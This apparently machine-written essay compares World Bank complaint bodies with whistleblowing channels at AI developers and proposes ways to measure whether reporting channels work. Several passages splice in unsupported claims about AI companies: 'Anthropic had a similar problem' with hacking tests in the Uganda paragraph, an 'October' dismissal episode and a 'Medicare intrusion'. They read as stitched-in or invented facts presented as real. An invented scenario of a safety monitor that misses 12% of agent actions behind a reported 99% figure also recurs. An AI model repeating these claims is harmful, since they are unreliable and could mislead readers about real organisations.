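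The Panel probably receives few cases partly because it is hard to access, though the small caseload may also mean that the Bank causes little harm. The World Bank Group's Boards engaged a task force to consider merging the Group's complaints bodies, and the task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) found the Panel's entry conditions more complex and restrictive than those at comparable banks. The Panel replied that it should be a last resort, and that looser rules could flood it with cases that management's own grievance service now handles. The task force disagreed, taking the hundreds of complaints that service handles each year as a sign that many people are content to deal with management first.

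The best-known success concerns a road project in Uganda, where residents complained that construction workers had sexually abused girls. The Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015, and the Panel's report the next year exposed serious failures in how the Bank managed such risks. In response, the Bank helped the children and set up a task force on gender-based violence. But investigators later found child sexual abuse at a chain of schools in which the Group's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), had invested. The Bank Information Center cites this as evidence that one part of the Group does not learn from another. Anthropic had a similar problem when it stopped its hacking tests but left its web test running.

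A complaint about a road project in Bolivia had a worse result. The Panel registered it in January 2023 and found that management's failure to follow its own policies had led to harm. Management was still carrying out its action plan in March 2026, and the Bank Information Center reports that the communities say they have received no redress.

Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) examined all 2,270 complaints made to 16 such bodies up to 2022. Only 15% of closed complaints led to any commitment by a bank or its client, and 10% led to a completed commitment. These figures include complaints that the bodies rejected as ineligible. Among eligible complaints, the figures were 46% and 31%. Accountability Counsel is not a neutral source, since it helps communities bring these complaints. But its figures may be too favourable to the Panel, because most of the information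 about remedies in the Panel's cases comes from the Bank's management, usually without an independent check.

The Panel's limited powers help explain why its findings often lead to no change. Unlike its counterparts at other development banks, it cannot recommend how to fix the problems it finds. Management writes the action plan, carries it out and reports on its own progress twice a year, as in the Inspection Panel's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). The Panel can check the work only if the Board agrees. It scores each case on eight questions, such as whether the harm could happen again and whether complainants risk retaliation. It proposes a check of the documents if three to five answers are "yes", and a visit if six or more are. The Panel first recommended such a check in the 2025 financial year, for a coastal project in Togo that was the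 subject of a complaint registered in September 2021.

In June 2026 the Group's other investigative body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), suffered a worse setback. It had found that IFC broke its own sustainability rules when it invested in six Cambodian microfinance lenders, whose borrowers had lost land and livelihoods. IFC's management argued that the rules did not cover microfinance. Two advocates for affected communities say in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) that the board set the finding aside and barred the CAO from taking other microfinance complaints, and that the CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned because of this. In a statement published by IFC (2026), the board thanked her for strengthening the CAO's independent role.

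That dispute matters for AI because safety frameworks have the same weakness. A complaints body that judges an organisation by the organisation's own rules can lose a case if the organisation later decides that those rules never applied. At Anthropic, the officer who receives most reports of breaches also interprets the policy.

The Group's Boards voted the same month to merge the Panel, the mediation service and the CAO into one body that will report to them. The World Bank Group (2026) promises not to weaken existing protections and says current cases will continue. But in *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), the Bretton Woods Project doubts that the merger will strengthen accountability, partly because the Boards approved it before anyone had written the new body's policy. The Panel's chair has also been acting head of the CAO since August, under a decision the CAO (2026)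 announced.

### Who can hear an appeal at an AI developer

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a right of appeal for reporters. Both have people or bodies that could hear one, but an unhappy reporter often has no direct way to reach them:

| Possible recipient | What it could do | Can a reporter go there directly? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Question management on the board's behalf | The published policy gives no route. Compliance may pass a concern on. |
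| Anthropic's alternative recipient | Take a report instead of the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, for a new report. The policy does not mention complaints about a closed one. |
| Anthropic's board | Overrule management | Only if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct. Otherwise the board gets quarterly updates. |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect most directors and request an outside review of a risk report | No published route. |
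| Google DeepMind's internal escalation | Unclear, because the policy is not public | Yes, by the company's account, if it misses its own deadlines. |

OpenAI's arrangement is odd because an outside reviewer, Transluce, has a better right of appeal to the Safety and Security Committee than an employee does. The engineer can also write to the committee, but no published rule requires the committee to reply. Google DeepMind's route would help with the four-month delay but might not help with the biased reviewer.

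Under SB 53, a large developer's directors see covered employees' anonymous reports and management's response, but the law does not require the directors to ask whether the reporter accepts that response. A developer could easily fix this by including the reporter's reply, in their own words, in the directors' papers.

Anthropic's Trust would be a sensible place for complaints about handling, because it can influence the board without running the company. Trustees couldn't investigate many complaints themselves, but they could ask an external reviewer to do it, as they already can for risk reports. OpenAI could give its committee the same role, though a committee of directors is closer to the decisions people complain about.

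These routes would serve employees. The World Bank's Panel takes complaints from outsiders, and AI developers have published nothing similar for them. Services Australia could complain to OpenAI about waiting 29 days to hear of the Medicare intrusion, or ask its own government to act, but OpenAI has no independent panel to examine the delay.

### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

Several people have proposed an ombudsman for AI, mostly to help members of the public harmed by automated decisions. Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* (2022) describes a plan for an independent arbiter of complaints that would also keep a public record of AI incidents, so developers could learn from each other's mistakes. The Australian consumer group CHOICE backs a digital ombudsman that could decide complaints about online harm, including harm from AI. It also wants a separate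 AI commissioner with full regulatory powers.

Two proposals from 2026 would move complaint handling closer to government. In March Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker of Russia's lower house, suggested a commissioner who would hear complaints about AI decisions, analyse errors in algorithms and help settle disputes before they reach court, according to www1.ru's *Омбудсмен в сфере ИИ может появиться в России* (2026). In May a member of New York's city council introduced a bill to create an office to receive complaints about AI that breaks consumer protection law and to recommend enforcement. The New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee.

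The EU has gone further and opened complaint routes. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* takes complaints from people and organisations about certain breaches of the AI Act. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) reports that two of the AI Office's three routes require complainants to give their names. But a regulator that looks for breaches of the law isn't an ombudsman for people who report problems. None of these proposals or routes clearly covers an engineer's complaint that a company assigned a biased reviewer to a safety report.

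One objection to an AI ombudsman is that it would lack technical expertise. Ireland's children's ombudsman raised this problem in April 2026, when it asked for more money and for access to the technical experts of the country's planned AI Office so that it could use its new powers under the AI Act (Ombudsman for Children's Office's *OCO Submission Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). An office that judged only how reports were handled would need less expertise, and it could hire specialists case by case, as the World Bank's Panel does. But it would still need enough to recognise which evidence was important when deciding whether a reviewer had ignored any.

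An ombudsman open to the whole public would also need enough staff to find the serious cases. The European Ombudsman attributes part of its 54% rise in complaints to AI tools that suggested the office to people looking for help. An AI ombudsman could keep the number of complaints manageable by accepting them only from people who have already had an answer to their report, or waited too long for one.

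Secrecy is harder to deal with. An ombudsman would need the logs, the review file and private interviews with staff. The World Bank's management has to give the Panel all available project documents and let it talk to staff, because the Board that created the Panel also controls management. A private developer would have to agree to such access or be required by law to give it. The ombudsman could then publish a finding such as "the reviewer had helped design the monitor" without revealing how the monitor works. Explaining publicly why 12% matters without helping attackers would be much harder.

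Critics can also fairly object that an ombudsman who can only make recommendations will be easy to ignore. Binding power over safety decisions would solve that problem, but a complaints office would then decide whether agents should run, even though it isn't responsible for the systems and probably knows less about them than the company does. A narrower power would suit the engineer's case. The ombudsman could order a new review by someone who took no part in the original decision, set a date for it and publish the company's answer.

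## Measuring whether the channel works

An ombudsman can find out whether a company mishandled one report, but the company also needs to know how many people saw a problem and never reported it. Seven measures read together give a fair picture of this, and organisations outside AI have published figures for most of them.

### Seven measures and their benchmarks

The largest set of figures is in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 4,052 organisations that received 2.37 million reports in 2025. NAVEX sells reporting hotlines, including the one Anthropic uses. Safecall, another hotline vendor, published its own *Whistleblowing Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, does not sell hotlines and surveyed 134 companies. In England, National Health Service (NHS) staff can take concerns to Freedom to Speak Up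 guardians, and the National Guardian's Office publishes data on these cases in *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026).

| Measure | How to calculate it | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | All reports ÷ number of staff × 100 | NAVEX: median 1.65. Safecall: 0.27. ASIC: median 0.22 |
| Anonymous share | Anonymous reports ÷ all reports | NAVEX: median 55%. National Guardian's Office: 12.4% |
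| Substantiation rate | Allegations found wholly or partly true ÷ allegations decided either way | NAVEX: median 44%. ASIC: average 24% |
| Time to close | Days from receiving a report to closing it | NAVEX: median 28. ASIC: average 49 for an investigation |
| Share leading to a change | Substantiated reports followed by a repair or correction ÷ all substantiated reports | No comparable figure |
| Later retaliation | Reporters harmed because of their report ÷ all reporters | National Guardian's Office: perceived harm in 2.9% of cases |
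| Would report again | "Yes" answers ÷ all reporters who gave feedback | National Guardian's Office: 75.9% |

The report rates differ more than sevenfold, partly because the sources count different things. NAVEX leaves out any organisation that received fewer than ten reports in the year, so one with 500 staff appears only if it received at least two per 100. ASIC included the 22% of companies that received no reports. In the NAVEX data, organisations that log all reports, including those made in conversation or by e-mail, had a median of 2.36 per 100 staff, compared with 1.06 for those that log only web and telephone reports. A developer that started logging reports made in conversation might double its rate without anyone becoming more willing to speak. It should therefore compare its rate mainly with its own rates from earlier years, counted in the same way.

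The share of reports made anonymously also depends on the channel. In the NAVEX data, the median share was 71% for web reports but 3% for those made in person or by other routes. A rise in anonymous reporting could mean that staff are more afraid, or just that more of them are reporting online because the company has built a better web form.

A high substantiation rate may mean that investigators are thorough, or that staff report only what they can already prove. Closing cases quickly may be a bad sign. ASIC found that companies averaging less than three weeks per investigation substantiated 15% of reports, while slower groups substantiated 26–33%. The fast group had only four companies, so this is weak evidence at most.

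The share of reports that lead to a change is probably the most important measure for AI safety, but the benchmarks cover it worst. In ASIC's survey, 42% of companies named disciplinary action as the most common outcome of a substantiated report. If the developer in the invented example disciplined someone over the 99% figure but left the monitor missing 12% of actions, it would record an outcome without having fixed the monitor.

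Retaliation is hard to count because the figures usually depend on the victim reporting again. Allegations of retaliation made up 1.2% of reports in the NAVEX data, and investigators substantiated 16% of those allegations. A developer could learn more by tracking the reviews, pay and departures of everyone who reported over the next two years and comparing them with those of similar colleagues.

Small numbers of reports will limit all these measures at an AI company. A company with 3,000 staff would receive about seven reports a year at the ASIC median rate, or about 50 at the NAVEX median. Nearly half the reports in the NAVEX data concern workplace conduct, such as harassment, so perhaps only a handful would concern AI safety. If reviewers substantiated four out of ten safety reports, that result would be compatible with a long-run substantiation rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

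### Nine years of figures from the NHS

Staff brought 37,770 cases to Freedom to Speak Up guardians in 2025/26, more than five times the 7,087 in 2017/18. The share concerning patient safety or quality fell from 32.0% to 17.5%, though the number of such cases almost tripled. Most of the growth came from other subjects, including staff wellbeing. If an AI developer published only its total number of cases, readers couldn't tell whether anyone was reporting failed safeguards.

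Guardians also ask people whether they would speak up again. In 2019/20, 85.3% said yes, but by 2025/26 this had fallen to 75.9% of 10,387 replies. The share saying no rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%, while the share saying "I don't know" rose from 6.5% to 14.3%. It seems that more people became unsure about the process than rejected it.

Replies equalled about 27.5% of cases in both years, so a change in the response rate probably doesn't explain the drop. But nobody knows how the people who didn't reply would have answered, and the question wasn't put to anyone who was too frightened to approach a guardian.

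The NHS Staff Survey reaches some of those people. According to the National Guardian's Office, the survey's score for raising concerns fell in the latest results, and fewer staff felt safe to speak up or were confident of a response. Guardians' caseloads were still close to their record, so high caseloads evidently don't prove that staff feel safe.

The National Guardian's Office built a data series on guardians' cases that may continue after the office closes. Its *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026) is its last, but NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up data collection* (2026) gives instructions for recording guardians' cases.

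### Whether more reports go with fewer lawsuits

The strongest evidence on companies comes from Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. The data came from the vendor NAVEX, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Stubben and Welch treated a system as more active if more employees used it, if reports contained more information and if management followed up more often.

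*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' own summary of a 2018 draft, gives the size of the associations. Each figure below corresponds to an increase of one standard deviation in use of the system, which is a typical difference between firms.

| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
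| Total legal settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Firms with more misconduct would probably have both more internal reports and more lawsuits, so differences in misconduct can't explain why firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits. Stubben and Welch think internal reports help managers deal with problems before they reach court. They also found no evidence that firms with active internal reporting systems were the subject of more reports to regulators.

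Good management could explain the pattern too. Firms with active systems tended to be older and more profitable, and in a subsample of large firms, those with weaker governance used their systems less. A well-run firm may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment, so an AI developer can't use the percentages to estimate how many lawsuits it would avoid by encouraging reports.

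Lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety, because a false monitoring figure may never lead to one. The study does give boards a good reason not to see a high number of reports as bad in itself. The researchers wrote in a 2018 article for NAVEX Global that many executive teams had told compliance officers their "goal" was zero reports. A company can easily get zero reports by not telling staff that the channel exists.

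### What zero reports can mean

When 21st Century Fox was accused of ignoring misconduct by a television host, it replied that no employee had ever reported the host on its anonymous hotline. Several people familiar with the company's practices said there had been no discussion of a hotline, though the company maintained that it had one (Soltes, 2018, *The Difficulty of Being Good*).

Suppose 20 people at the invented developer see a serious problem, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If each has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does falls to 0.7 to the power of 20, or less than 0.1%. The board would see zero reports in both cases, but that would be much stronger evidence of safety in the second.

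The number of witnesses matters just as much:

| People who saw the problem | Chance of no report if each reports with probability 0.1 | Chance of no report if each reports with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 1 | 90% | 70% |

If only the engineer knows about the monitoring gap, most likely no one will report it, even at the company with the more trusted channel. Suppose the board initially sees a 50% chance that such a problem exists. If one person would have known about it and had a 10% chance of reporting it, hearing nothing should lower the board's estimate only to 47%. If 20 people would have known, each with a 10% chance of reporting it, the estimate should fall to 11%.

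The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues talk to each other. If there is a 10% chance that all 20 hear about a dismissed reporter and decide to keep quiet, the chance of no report is at least 10%, however willing they would otherwise have been.

ASIC accepts that a company can receive no reports for innocent reasons, such as being small or having managers who solve problems before anyone files a report. But staff awareness also seems to affect reporting. In ASIC's figures for companies with at least 5,000 employees, the median was 0.45 reports per 100 staff where training was repeated, 0.19 where staff were trained only on joining, and 0.05 where they had no training. These are only associations in small groups, but companies with repeated training are unlikely to have had nine times as much wrongdoing as those with no training.

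### Separating safety from silence

A staff survey can estimate the probability that the board doesn't know about a serious safety problem. It should ask everyone whether they saw such a problem in the past year, whether they reported it, and if not, why not. If 20 people say they saw one and two of them reported it, the reporting rate is about 10%. The organisation can use the reasons to decide what to fix, such as telling staff about the channel if they have never heard of it, or protecting them better if they expect punishment.

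The survey has to be anonymous, and preferably somebody outside the company should run it. People who distrust the reporting channel may also distrust the survey, so a good result could overstate confidence in the channel. Several people may also describe the same problem, so the number of people reporting problems is not a count of separate problems.

Planted test reports show what happens after somebody speaks up. Soltes sent each of nearly 250 firms four invented inquiries about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the firms had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line, a web link to the wrong page or an e-mail address that bounced. More than 90% of firms responded promptly, which suggests that most companies do not ignore their hotlines.

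A prompt reply doesn't show that anyone will investigate. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, who wrote that before 2014 nobody at the company had adequately investigated usable tips from its ethics hotline. At least seven calls over two years had pointed to a theft scheme that eventually cost more than $100,000. The manager thought the loss might have been only $7,000 if the company had properly investigated the first call.

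An AI developer's test of its complaints channel should continue into the review. With the board's approval, a tester could submit two copies of a log with a harmless, invented discrepancy between them and see whether the reviewer finds it. The tester would record how long each step took and whether anyone tried to identify the reporter. Someone who knows about the test should be ready to stop it before the company shuts down a real system or suspects a real employee.

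The survey and the test answer different questions, since a tester risks no career by reporting:

| Staff survey | Planted report | Most likely explanation of a low count |
|---|---|---|
| Few people saw a problem | Reaches a competent reviewer | There were few problems to report |
| Many saw one but few reported it | Reaches a competent reviewer | Staff don't know about the channel or don't trust it |
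| Many say they reported one | Gets lost | The channel loses reports |
| Few people saw a problem | Gets lost | The year was quiet, but the channel would fail when needed |

The first row still doesn't prove that the systems are safe, because staff can't report a fault that nobody has noticed. Anthropic, for example, found the intrusions it had missed only when it searched its records.

### What AI companies disclose

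AIWI's *AI Companies* rates how much developers reveal about their whistleblowing systems. Level 0 means a company says it has a policy. Level 1 requires the policy to be public, including its scope, procedures and protections. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports and their outcomes, retaliation complaints, reporters' satisfaction and staff awareness.

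AIWI places OpenAI at Level 1, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI at Level 0, and no company at Level 2. The table is undated and may predate Anthropic's noncompliance policy, though that policy covers only part of the company's whistleblowing arrangements. The levels measure openness, not quality, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing poor results. Publishing figures is not unusual elsewhere; AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about their whistleblowing cases.

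The latest index from the Future of Life Institute grades governance and accountability on four indicators, three of which concern whistleblowing: the policy's transparency, its quality, and the company's reporting culture and record. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai received an F. The index's panel thought Meta had a reasonable policy on paper but had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

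These grades help compare companies' commitments, but they don't measure how well the channels work. The Future of Life Institute based them on public material and companies' own survey answers. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade doesn't reflect the October dismissals. Praise for "transparency" doesn't always mean that a policy is public. In Fortune (2025), the institute's Max Tegmark praised Google's openness about a whistleblower policy that Google had described in its survey answers but not published.

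The best available evidence about AI staff is thin. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage people from finding out how to report.

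AIWI gives no sample size or response rate, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part. The answers show that these fears exist at AI companies but not how common they are. The US nuclear regulator did report a response rate for its 2020 staff survey.

### What outsiders still cannot check

The value of Anthropic's 2025 answer to METR, that nobody had reported noncompliance related to sabotage, depends on how many employees could have seen a problem and how likely they were to report it. Anthropic has published neither. No leading developer regularly publishes the figures that an outsider would need to check:

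- how many safety concerns staff raised, including informal questions
- how many of those concerns reviewers substantiated
- how many substantiated concerns led to a repair or a public correction
- how many reporters later left the company, and why
- how many staff know about the channel and would use it

Readers could still doubt the published totals, because the company decides what counts as a report. Anthropic could answer a concern as an informal question, and OpenAI could close one without a formal investigation. An external reviewer with access to the files could check a random sample of closed concerns, including informal ones, to see whether the company had classified them fairly and made the promised repairs. The reviewer would also need to survey staff to find people who had never reported anything.

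Confidentiality is a fair reason not to publish details of every case. If a company receives only two safety reports in a year, colleagues might guess who made them. The company could combine figures from several years, or give a range such as "fewer than five", and still publish the results of its staff survey.
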